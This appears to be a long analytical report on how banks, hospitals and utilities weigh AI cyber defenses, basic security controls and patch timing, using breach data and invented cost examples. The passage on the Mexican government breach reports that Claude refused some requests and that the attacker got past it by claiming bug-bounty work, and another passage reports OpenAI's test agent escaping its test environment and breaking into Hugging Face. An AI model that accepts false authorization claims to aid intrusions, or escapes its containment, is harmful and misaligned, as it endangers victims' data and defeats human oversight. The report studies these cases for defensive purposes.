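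Another Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summary, of the FCA's review of how firms are preparing for frontier AI, reports that firms may need to find out where fixes will pile up and whether they can speed up their processes "without creating operational instability". The review lists validation and patch testing among the likely bottlenecks, and these are the steps a cautious institution would least like to shorten.

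The practices are non-binding, so a bank cannot claim that they required it to keep its software in monitor-only mode. Regulators also expect boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not just that they are well designed. This test is demanding for a new AI defense, but a bank that declines one has to apply the same test to its night-shift staff.

### Weak and strong precaution

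Environmental law has a general form of this argument, called the precautionary principle. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong version, anyone who wants to do something that might cause serious harm must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

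Either side of the argument about AI defenses can cite the weak version. A bank can use it to justify restricting software that might stop payments, even without proof that it will. A supervisor can use it to justify buying the same software, because it permits cost-effective measures against AI attackers before the threat is certain. Only the strong version makes keeping the software off the default.

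The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked that version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that inaction has risks too, so a rule against anything not proven safe forbids inaction as well as action. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from side effects, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. Under such a rule, the bank could neither isolate machines automatically nor stay in monitor-only mode, because it cannot show that either is safe. Monitor-only mode leaves attackers alone until an analyst wakes up.

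Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others. That is plausible in a bank. If an AI defense cuts off the payments server, everyone knows which team switched it on, but most people will blame the criminals for a break-in that happened because the defense was off.

Defenders of precaution can accept all this and still use the principle to decide who has to produce the evidence. When nobody knows the error rate, an institution needs a default, and it makes sense to choose the one whose mistakes are reversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open can be valuable if the alternative is irreversible and waiting brings information. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower precautionary principle for irreversible and catastrophic harms. The case for caution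 is stronger when many institutions share the harm, because one bank should not be the only judge of losses that fall on others.

The imaginary bank shows what such a burden of proof could achieve. Its software saves an expected $1 million a year, but each wrongful isolation of the payments server costs $10 million. Suppose the bank thinks this is equally likely to happen once every two years or once every 20 years. The expected cost is $5 million a year in the first case and $500,000 in the second, an average of $2.75 million. That is more than the software saves, so the bank should keep it off given what it knows now.

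But the bank can estimate the rate by running the software in monitor-only mode and counting how often it would have isolated a healthy machine. Across 2,000 similar servers, three months should produce about 250 such mistakes at the higher rate and about 25 at the lower one. If the count is about 25, the bank should switch the software on and gain $500,000 a year, but if it is about 250, leaving the software off avoids a loss of $4 million a year. The trial is better than either switching the software on immediately or leaving it off forever, as long as the payments server behaves like the others.

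Once the bank in the example has counted 25 mistakes, each further month of testing costs it about $42,000, and the bank learns very little from it. At that point, the burden of proof becomes an excuse for delay. A burden of proof amounts to a ban unless it has a stated standard and a date for the decision.

Declining to deploy a defense can also cause irreversible harm. If a defensive tool wrongly interrupts a bank's payments, the bank can usually restore them after a few hours, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the tool. A hospital should require evidence that software is reliable before letting it isolate a ward's computers, but anyone who wants to leave a code scanner unused should have to explain why.

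### What the cautious view predicts

If the case for caution is right, monitor-only trials should regularly reveal harmful mistakes that suppliers' own tests missed. Institutions that skip the trials should suffer more outages caused by their own defenses, and those outages should do more harm than the intrusions that early deployment prevented. We should also see institutions that share a product sometimes fail at the same time. When a supplier or a government withdraws a tool, the institutions that kept staff and manual procedures should cope much better than those that did not.

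Several findings would weaken the case for caution. Wrongful isolations might prove rare and last only minutes, even at institutions that gave the software full powers early. Investigators might repeatedly find that a monitor-only tool had raised the right alert but nobody acted before the damage was done. Long trials might almost never change deployment decisions. If attackers seldom managed to turn AI defenses against their owners, much of the worry about deep access would be hypothetical.

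A count of reported incidents cannot establish whether AI defenses make institutions safer. Financial News reports that cyber incident reports to the FCA in October 2026 were 52% higher than the previous 18-month peak, but that total does not show how many of the affected firms had an AI defense running, or what powers it had. A useful comparison would need both facts, and would have to compare outages caused by defenses with losses from attacks. It would also need to cover similar institutions, since a bank that tests its tools carefully probably installs its fixes carefully too.

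## The case for basic security controls first

A third view is that the choice about AI matters less than either side thinks, because attackers mostly get in through weaknesses that institutions have known how to fix for years. Its supporters want a hospital to put four basic controls in place before it buys an AI defense. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Network segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. Tested backups are copies of data that staff have practiced restoring. The fourth control is patching software promptly.

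Crisanto and colleagues share much of this view in their September 2026 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. They warn that firms which have underinvested in the fundamentals "should not expect AI-enabled defences to stand in for them", and expect those firms to become more exposed as models improve.

Buying AI tools may also take staff time away from basic security controls. If a hospital's only two security engineers spend six months fitting detection software to its network, they cannot use that time to check every login page. This worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

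### AI attacks on ordinary weaknesses

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the records presumably include duplicates and people who have died. The attacker relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Drawing on the security company Gambit, Crisanto and colleagues report that Claude Code carried out an estimated 75% of the remote hacking and that a subscription starts at about $20 a month. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorization. The attacker got around this partly by claiming to be looking for security flaws in return for a reward, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Crisanto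 and colleagues describe a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

AI let the attacker turn raw data from hundreds of servers into a list of targets and tailor exploits in hours rather than days or weeks. Yet many of the weaknesses were ordinary, and the investigators judged that the agencies could have addressed them with patching, regular password changes, segmentation and endpoint detection. Gambit first published its findings as it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make the attack sound exotic. That makes its conclusion about standard controls somewhat more believable. But the conclusion doesn't cover every weakness, and nobody can test it by rerunning the attack against better-secured agencies.

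Basic controls and AI also overlap in the investigators' list, which includes endpoint detection, an AI defense that a cautious bank might leave in monitor-only mode.

The same attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Without being told to look for such systems, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the industrial equipment and recognized its importance. The server's login page required a single password. Claude compiled a list of default passwords and others specific to the utility and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems. A hard-to-guess password may have been all that stopped the attack. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that utilities need both basic controls and a way to detect intruders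 who get past them.

A second campaign in the same weeks supports the case for basics more clearly. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) found no sign that the attackers had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. They tried commonly reused passwords on internet-facing login pages that did not require a second factor. Their notes, which they left on a public server, record repeated failures against patched software and closed ports. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

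These attackers could not fix an exploit that failed, so their failures are weak evidence of how a patched network would fare against the Astra models, which took over a network with no planted way in. The attackers also tended to move on to softer targets, so good basic controls protect a bank partly because others have neglected theirs. The bank would lose some of that protection if every other bank caught up.

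### One portal without multi-factor login

Change Healthcare carries claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacists and insurers. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor login. The criminals moved through the network, copied data, and on February 21 released ransomware that encrypted Change's systems. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, gave this account to the Senate Finance Committee (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

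UnitedHealth immediately cut off Change's data centers to keep the attack from spreading. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small practices struggled to pay their staff. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers in early payments and interest-free loans. Southwick (2024) reports from the hearing that it also paid a $22 million ransom. Senator Ron Wyden told Witty that "cybersecurity 101" could have stopped the hack, according to The Republic's *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication*.

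Wyden was probably right about this route. A second factor would have made the stolen password much less useful, and adding one didn't require an AI defense. But Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth already required multi-factor login across the company, and that experts at Change had published security advice for the healthcare industry. The company had the knowledge and money to apply this requirement everywhere, but it missed a portal.

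People who favor AI defenses can also cite this case. The criminals spent nine days inside the network, and Witty's written testimony gives no sign that anyone noticed them before the ransomware attack. Detection software that could isolate machines might have cut off one portal or a few servers during that time. UnitedHealth eventually disconnected whole data centers by hand, which was far more disruptive.

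### What insurance claims show

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organizations, offers better evidence than a handful of cases about which controls usually matter most. The best predictor of trouble was an organization's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach, and the second best was how quickly it patched. In one study, companies with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a cyber insurance claim, and companies using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

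The findings on the other basic controls are less consistent. Multi-factor login cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but in the insurance broker Marsh's study of whole organizations, it was the weakest of eleven controls. The review suggests that uneven rollout may explain the gap, and Change Healthcare fits that explanation. Companies that kept backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than those without them, but those that could recover their data paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest. That difference is a good reason to test backups.

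The review concludes that how an organization runs a control matters more than whether it has one, so laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk much. Witty, by contrast, told the Senate that UnitedHealth supports mandatory minimum standards, with funding and training for places such as rural hospitals. The company already had a rule requiring a second factor, but Change's portal lacked one, which counts against relying on a rule alone. An outside inspector might still have found the unprotected portal.

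None of the 18 studies was a randomized trial, and well-run companies tend to do many things well. For example, companies with multi-factor login also paid ransoms less often, although a login check doesn't help them restore their data. The studies also predate the frontier models of 2026.

The insurance data also don't put basic controls clearly ahead of AI. *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, from Insurance Business, reports that endpoint detection, monitoring and staff training did best in Marsh's 2025 study, which compared companies' answers about 12 controls with their claims. Marsh McLennan reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If a company counts endpoint detection as basic, as it reasonably might by now, "basics first" is partly an argument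 for deploying AI.

### Substitute or complement

The disagreement is partly about whether AI defenses substitute for basic controls, and so are most useful to institutions whose controls are poor, or complement those controls, and so are most useful to institutions whose controls are already good.

Suppose a neglected bank has an 8% yearly chance of a serious intrusion, a well-kept bank has a 2% chance, and AI detection stops half of the attacks that pass through machines it covers. If it covers a share *c* of the machines that attacks pass through, a bank's risk falls from *r* to *r* × (1 − *c*/2). With full coverage, the risk falls from 8% to 4% at the neglected bank and from 2% to 1% at the well-kept bank. The software looks like a substitute for basic controls because it reduces risk more at the neglected bank.

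But a neglected bank probably doesn't know about all its machines, just as Equifax didn't in 2017. If the software covers only a quarter of the machines that attackers pass through, the neglected bank's risk falls to 7%, and it gains no more than the well-kept bank does with full coverage. With any less coverage, it gains less than the well-kept bank, and the software behaves like a complement. A code scanner is more clearly a complement, since its findings do little for a bank that can't install the fixes.

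In this example, good basic controls alone (2%) protect the neglected bank better than AI alone (4% at best). That supports Crisanto and colleagues' warning, but it does not settle what the bank should do first. Dividing up an old network might take two years, while detection software might be working on most machines within two months. The bank would be foolish to delay the software until the network was finished.

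### Labor and unknown flaws

Basic controls take a lot of work to maintain. Somebody has to find every portal, check who still needs access, test each fix and practice restoring the backups, then repeat all of this as the network changes. Companies now differ less in whether they have the controls than in how well they maintain them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). If skilled labor is the main constraint, AI that does some of this work may let a small institution maintain the basic controls, provided it can pay for the tools.

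Some evidence suggests that automating basic security controls helps. In Marsh's 2023 study, organizations that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident, the largest difference for any control, Business Wire reports. Those organizations may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. This kind of automation doesn't require a frontier model. Change Healthcare shows that money and expertise don't guarantee good basic security. A simple program could have listed the portals without a second factor, though staff would have had to set it to check the right systems and then act on the list.

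A more serious limitation of basic controls is that an institution cannot patch a flaw it doesn't know about. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described criminals who had a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor login, and Google has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and build the exploit. Google worked with the vendor to disrupt the planned mass attack. The criminals needed a valid password to use the exploit, so ordinary password security would still have helped.

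The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 also combined unknown flaws with familiar weaknesses. OpenAI's test agent escaped from its test environment through an unknown flaw, then used stolen login details and other flaws to break into Hugging Face. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion. Patching could not have fixed the unknown flaw in time, but some basic controls work even when nobody knows the flaw. An attacker cannot reach a login page that the bank has taken off the internet, and segmentation limits the damage after any break-in. Unknown flaws are therefore a reason to add detection while maintaining these basic controls.

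### Agreement, and a missing comparison

Few people on either side would disagree with supervisors' current advice. Crisanto and colleagues find that authorities in many countries want institutions to keep the same controls but run them faster, more continuously and increasingly with AI support. In its guidance, a British group of banks and public authorities expects the time allowed for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. The two sides still disagree about where an institution with limited money and staff should start.

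The best evidence would come from comparing institutions that have equally good basic controls and differ only in their use of AI defenses. The same comparison among institutions with equally poor controls would show whether AI can partly make up for neglect. No published study seems to have made either comparison. The review of 18 studies includes an IBM report that compared four kinds of monitoring. AI-driven monitoring had the strongest link to lower breach costs, but the companies that used it may also have had better basic controls.

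Such a study would need to be very large if it counted only serious intrusions. Suppose AI lowers the yearly chance of one from 4% to 3%, as in the imaginary bank's original calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 5,300 institutions with AI and 5,300 without it for a year, which is more in total than the number of banks in the United States.

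*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no source that reports financial-sector breaches by how much the attackers used AI. Even a large comparison of breach records might therefore not show whether AI defenses help against attackers who use AI.

Staged attacks would avoid both problems. A supervisor could hire testers to attack copies of the same networks many times, with and without AI, while varying the basic controls and the AI defenses separately. The supervisor could then measure how much each adds to the other. However, testers may behave differently from criminals, and tests on copied networks would not measure the disruption to customers when the software isolates the wrong server.

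## How long software flaws stay open and whether AI shortens that time

Patching is probably the easiest of the four basic controls to measure, and organizations got slower at it in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers the patching records of more than 13,000 organizations. It counts only the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which institutions have the most reason to fix. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. They fixed another 58% on only some machines and left 16% untouched.

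In 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% the year before. The breach data end in October 2025 and the patching data at the end of that year, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The flaws that Mythos Preview and its successors have found since then therefore cannot explain the slowdown in patching. The figures also cannot show whether AI defenses help, but they provide a baseline for later measurements.

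### What the 43 days measure

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a much lower median of nine days, which did not change in 2025. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. The figures probably differ because nine days appears to be the time to fix a flaw on one machine, while 43 days is the time until an organization has fixed it everywhere. A bank with the same flaw on 400 laptops might fix half of them in nine days and the last one on day 43. An attacker needs only one unfixed laptop, so the higher figure is the better guide to danger. Even 43 days may understate patch latency, because Verizon starts counting when a scanner detects the flaw, and the maker may have released the fix earlier.

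The Qualys records also suggest why organizations slowed down. Each instance in the table is one listed flaw on one machine. Verizon publishes the totals and some of the shares still open, and the other figures follow from these by arithmetic.

| Year | Instances | Fixed within 28 days | Still open after 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 38 million | 31 million (45%) |
| 2024 | 296 million | 216 million | 80 million (27%) |
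| 2025 | 527 million | 343 million | 184 million (35%) |

Organizations fixed 59% more instances within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, but they had 78% more to fix. Verizon concludes that they have a capacity problem. Counting instances exaggerates the growth in work, since one update can fix ten flaws on a machine at once. The typical organization had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11, which is a much smaller rise but still a large one for a team that hasn't grown.

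When fixes arrive faster than a bank can install them, the backlog grows every month. Suppose a bank's engineers can test and install 15 fixes a month. If 14 arrive each month, they keep up. If researchers using AI find more flaws and 20 fixes arrive each month, the bank is 60 fixes behind after a year, even though its engineers are working as fast as before. AI would help this bank most by increasing the number of fixes its engineers can test and install each month.

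Attackers exploited software flaws to start 22% of breaches in finance, 20% in healthcare and 40% in public administration. Faster patching may explain the lower shares in finance and healthcare, but a large number of breaches from phished passwords would also lower a sector's share, even if it patched badly. Verizon also warns that reporting rules differ between sectors, and its chapters on these three give no patching times.

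Some utilities have flaws that they cannot fix by patching faster. Verizon describes mining and utility companies that reach remote sites through cellular modems whose makers no longer support them. Between June and October 2025, its scans found 45,000 to 50,000 unsupported modems with a management page open to the internet, though they may not all belong to such companies. These modems are unlikely to get new fixes, so Verizon suggests separating them from the rest of the network until their owners can replace them.

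### When attacks begin

Google measured a mean time to exploit of 63 days for 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. At that pace, a patch that took 43 days would often have arrived in time. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean had fallen to minus seven days in 2025. Adrian and colleagues find the same trend in a separate set of data.

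A few flaws that spies have used in secret for months can pull the mean down to minus seven days, even when fast patching still works against most of the rest. Suppose attackers use one flaw 60 days before its disclosure, and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after. The mean is minus seven days, yet a bank that patches within four days of disclosure would beat the attackers in three cases out of four.

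Time to exploit also ends at a flaw's first use against anyone. The first victims of an unknown flaw are often a spy agency's chosen targets, and an ordinary bank may not face the flaw until criminals start using it on everyone. The ESRB notes that frontier models can reportedly shrink the gap between first exploitation and widespread, automated exploitation from weeks to hours. Most regulated institutions should worry more about this than about the mean time to exploit falling below zero, because many of them patched during that gap.

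AI probably did not cause most of the fall since 2018. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames ordinary human and organizational failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions. In announcing its report, however, Verizon claimed that attackers' use of AI was shrinking the time for defense "from months to mere hours" (quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*). The report's patching figures do not measure this effect, and its breach data predate the models that would make the claim most plausible.

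### Why institutions wait

Waiting can be a sensible choice, because a patch can itself break a system. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to work out the best day to patch. For each day *t* after a patch comes out, they compare two expected costs:

- Cost of patching = p_fail(*t*) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing it
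- Cost of not patching = p_breach(*t*) × cost of recovering from a break-in

Here p_fail(*t*) is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet. It falls over time as other customers install the patch and report problems. The chance of a break-in, p_breach(*t*), rises as attack tools spread. Beattie and colleagues recommend patching on the first day that patching costs no more than not patching.

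To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001. Software makers had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, though one took 500. Discoveries slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they suggest patching at one of those two points. They could not estimate p_breach for institutions in general, because a public website for a controversial cause attracts far more attacks than a server behind a company's firewall.

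The 18% is probably too high as an estimate of how often patches do real damage, because a maker may revise a patch for minor reasons. One Microsoft patch counted as bad for six months because it conflicted with a larger update that Microsoft didn't release until the fourth month. Shostack, a co-author, acknowledged at the time that the team had not compared how severe different makers' faults were. The data are also about 25 years old, though the trade-off itself has held up better. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built an economic model of when large organizations should patch, in which each new patch is a shock to both confidentiality and availability.

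The rule in the 2002 paper picks the day when the two costs are equal, which is not generally the day when their total is lowest. A bank should instead ask whether waiting one more day saves more than it costs. If nobody is likely to learn anything new about a risky patch this week, waiting gains the bank nothing, even if the patch still looks more dangerous than the attackers.

The benefit of waiting also depends on others installing the patch sooner. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. If every bank waited ten days, they would all install the patch on day 10 and discover its faults at the same time.

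### The best day to patch

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the attackers. Suppose a new patch has a 4% chance of containing an undiscovered fault that would cost the bank $1 million, so the expected cost of installing it today is $40,000. That chance halves every five days as other customers try the patch, so the first day of waiting saves about $5,200, and each later day saves a little less. A successful attack through the unpatched flaw would cost $5 million.

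| When attacks start | Daily chance of a successful attack | Expected cost of a day's delay | Best day to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 0.2% | Nothing before day 30, then $10,000 | Day 30 |
| Day 0 | 0.2% | $10,000 | Day 0 |
| Day 0 | 0.05% | $2,500 | Day 6 |

If attacks start on day 30, waiting until then to patch costs nothing and lowers the expected damage from a bad patch from $40,000 to about $600. This was roughly the situation when attackers took two months to start. A bank that still waited 30 days after attackers had learned to start at once would accept an expected loss of about $290,000 from attacks to save $39,000.

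In practice, a bank doesn't know when attacks will start. Suppose it expects a 10% chance that they start immediately, with a daily risk of 0.2%, and a 90% chance of no attacks for a month. Each day's delay then costs an expected $1,000, and the best day to patch is day 12.

That is the day the imaginary bank patched its gateway, so with these numbers its schedule was reasonable when the patch came out. But attackers used the gateway flaw on day 3, and CISA then added it to the list. After that, each extra day of delay cost the bank $10,000 and saved it less than $3,500. Its mistake was keeping to the schedule even then. Change management can accommodate faster patching if the bank decides in advance which events, such as a CISA listing, will trigger immediate installation.

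If AI raises the chance that attackers start immediately from one in ten to slightly more than one in two, the bank should install the patch on the day it comes out rather than wait for news.

### Finding flaws and writing fixes

A flaw can stay open because nobody has found it, because the maker has not released a fix, or because customers have not installed the fix. AI has clearly made discovery faster. Adrian and colleagues mention a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg that had gone undetected in more than a million automated test runs. Newly published critical flaws averaged about seven a day from 2018 to 2021 and ten a day from 2022 to 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Between April 1 and mid-May 2026 they averaged almost 20 a day. The number of published flaws also grows with the software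 industry and the number of people looking for flaws, so AI may not explain the whole rise.

Finding a flaw makes a bank safer only after someone has written a fix and the bank has installed it. Until then, publishing the flaw can make the bank less safe, because attackers learn about it too. When Anthropic first reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. A count taken that early is weak evidence of how long repairs took, because by custom the finder of a serious flaw often gives the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing anything. A better measure would track how long the maker took to release a fix after Anthropic reported each flaw, and how long customers then took to install it.

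Firefox offers better evidence about repair. Its monthly security fixes rose sixfold, which shows that its developers could write and release fixes much faster than before, at least for a while. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will last or fall as the flaws run out.

A bank should not expect the same from most of its suppliers. Mozilla controls Firefox's code and sends updates straight to users, whose browsers mostly install them automatically. A single new version can contain a hundred fixes, so a sixfold rise in fixes need not mean more updates to install. The software that clears a bank's payments, by contrast, may come from several suppliers, run on old machines and need a weekend of testing for every change.

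DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built AI systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and correctly patched 43 of them. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

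The contest showed that AI could write working patches quickly and cheaply even before the 2026 models. But the judges had prepared the code and the tests, and no maintainer was responsible if a patch later broke a customer's system.

Verizon's data suggest that writing the patch rarely causes most of the delay. Companies with mature development processes typically need six to seven months to fix half the flaws they find in their own code, even in the most common categories. If an AI system can write a patch in 45 minutes, most of those months probably go to waiting for someone to decide that the flaw matters, review the change and test it. Many of the flaws may also be too minor to be urgent. Still, a bank that writes its own software could shorten this delay without waiting for a supplier.

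Volunteers who maintain free software have little time to review reports and patches. CIS's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix the flaws stagnates. It says the backlog has led to the closure of programs that paid people to report flaws, including the one at cURL, a tool that much other software uses to transfer data. If AI sends maintainers reports faster than they can check them, a real flaw may stay unfixed longer than it would have before. Sending a tested patch with each report would help more, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the patch.

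### Installing the fixes

The evidence that AI speeds up installation is much weaker. Each year from 2022 to 2025, 60% to 70% of the instances in the Qualys data were still open after seven days. Verizon suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that organizations cannot exceed however hard they try. Abbasi argues that more staff and better tools will not help while people have to assess and approve each change, and recommends software that makes repairs autonomously. Qualys promotes such a system, so it benefits if customers believe in the limit.

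The steady first-week rate fits Abbasi's explanation. If a committee meets every two weeks, hiring more engineers won't make it meet sooner. But some of the delay may be deliberate, because an institution that follows the advice from 2002 will wait at least ten days before applying most patches. Legal deadlines and approval rules also affect the pace.

Removing the committee doesn't require AI. Automatic updates already existed when Beattie and colleagues wrote, and Windows XP had them in 2001. Institutions avoid them on critical systems because they fear a bad patch. AI could help most by making bad patches easier to spot before installation, for example by writing tests for a bank's unusual setup and comparing how the system behaves with and without the patch.

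In the invented example, suppose AI testing could catch three quarters of the faults in patches on the first day, while finding no new security flaws. The chance of an undiscovered fault would fall from 4% to 1%, and a day of waiting would save only about $1,300. A bank with a 0.05% daily chance of a successful attack should then patch at once instead of waiting six days. Its total expected cost would fall from about $32,000 to $10,000, and it would be safer from both attackers and bad patches.

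AI might also help a bank choose what to patch first. Verizon looked at 1,526 flaws on CISA's list and found attack activity against 991 of them over 12 months. Nearly half of these were attacked almost every day, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024, so a bank that always patched the newest flaws first would leave many of them for later. Recent attacks are a better guide, because in Verizon's model the chance that attackers will use a flaw again within the next month halves after about 30 days without an attack and halves again by about 90 days.

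Some organizations already try to patch flaws before CISA lists them, choosing those that look likely to attract attackers. In 2025 they fixed 64 million instances before the flaw was listed, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew even faster, so the share fixed early fell from 17% to 12%.

Suppose a bank has 16 flaws to fix but can fix only five in the first week, and attackers will use one of the 16 that week. If the bank chooses at random, it has a 31% chance of fixing that flaw in time. If an AI system that tracks attackers' activity ranks that flaw in the top five 80% of the time, the bank's chance of leaving it open falls from 69% to 20%. The bank still fixes five flaws a week, so its median patching time would hardly change. AI could therefore make institutions much safer even if Verizon's figure stayed at 43 days or rose.

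### The cost of haste

The ESRB describes the choices institutions face when critical flaws arrive faster than they can handle them. They can patch quickly, but changing critical systems often and with little testing makes outages and rollbacks more likely. They can test thoroughly and leave known flaws open in the meantime. They can concentrate on the most serious flaws, but attackers may combine several minor ones into a serious attack. Banks usually assess the risk of each flaw separately, and the ESRB doubts that this method can cope with large numbers of critical flaws.

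Suppose that researchers using AI find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites depend on. The language's developers release an emergency fix, but word of the flaw has leaked early, so attackers may already be trying to exploit it. An institution can install the fix at once with almost no testing, or leave the flaw open while it tests the fix. It can also limit access to its site until the testing is done.

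Beattie and colleagues did not model switching a service off, reasoning that anyone who could do without it whenever a security fix came out probably shouldn't be running it at all. But a short interruption can be worthwhile if attacks are likely to begin within hours. A news site can limit access for an evening with little harm, but a hospital cannot do that with its medication records, so it has to choose between installing an untested patch and leaving the flaw open.

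If five days then passed without a wave of attacks, the emergency patching might have worked, or attackers might have been slower than people feared, making some of the haste unnecessary. The absence of attacks alone would not show which. Researchers could learn more by leaving a few decoy servers unpatched. If attackers broke into the decoys within five days, an institution that took 43 days to patch would have been in danger.

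Institutions can also break their own systems by patching too fast. The ESRB cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 to show how much harm a bad update can do, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often hurried patches cause outages. That estimate would also require a count of the quick patches that caused no trouble, which the press doesn't report. The bank in the invented example needs the estimate to decide how long to wait, because a 4% chance of a bad patch can justify waiting six days, while a 1% chance justifies no wait.

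### Data that would settle the question

If Verizon keeps to its usual calendar, its next report will cover breaches from November 2025 to October 2026, more than half of which falls after the Mythos announcement. If AI is speeding up the installation of fixes, the share of instances still open after seven days should fall below 60% for the first time. If AI mainly speeds up the discovery of flaws, institutions should have more listed flaws to fix, and the share still open after 28 days should rise above 35%.

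These totals would still mix institutions that use AI with those that don't. A better data set would record whether AI ranked, tested or installed each patch, when the maker released it, and any outage it caused. It would also record when the first known attack occurred and whether the machine was exposed to the internet. Researchers could then add up the days each machine stayed unpatched while attackers were using the flaw, and compare them with the hours of service lost to bad patches. Supervisors could fill the gap in Verizon's sector chapters by collecting this data separately from banks, hospitals and utilities.

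An experiment would be better still. For each new patch, a supervisor could randomly pick half of a group of banks to use AI testing while the others followed their usual process. One bank with 16 listed flaws a year would learn very little alone, but 100 such banks would provide 1,600 cases a year. That should be plenty to measure patching times, and the study would be far smaller than one that followed 10,600 institutions to count serious intrusions.

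Bad patches are rarer, so they are harder to study. If AI testing cut their share from 4% to 1%, the researchers would expect a bad patch in about 32 of the 800 ordinary cases and 8 of the 800 with AI. Normally that difference would be too large to attribute to chance. But banks share much of their software, so a single bad patch could account for most of the 32 cases, and the trial might have to run for several years to cover enough different patches.

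## Whether AI detection reduces the harm from attacks

Some intruders will get in even if an institution installs every fix on the day it comes out, but detection software can limit what they do once inside. The most quoted evidence that AI helps comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that organizations using AI and automation for security lost an average of $1.93 million less per breach. That would be a large saving compared with the average breach cost of $4.99 million.

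The Ponemon Institute, a research company, collected the data for IBM from 602 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that the savings are for extensive users of AI and automation compared with non-users, and that the extensive users also found and contained breaches sooner.

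### What the $1.93 million can show

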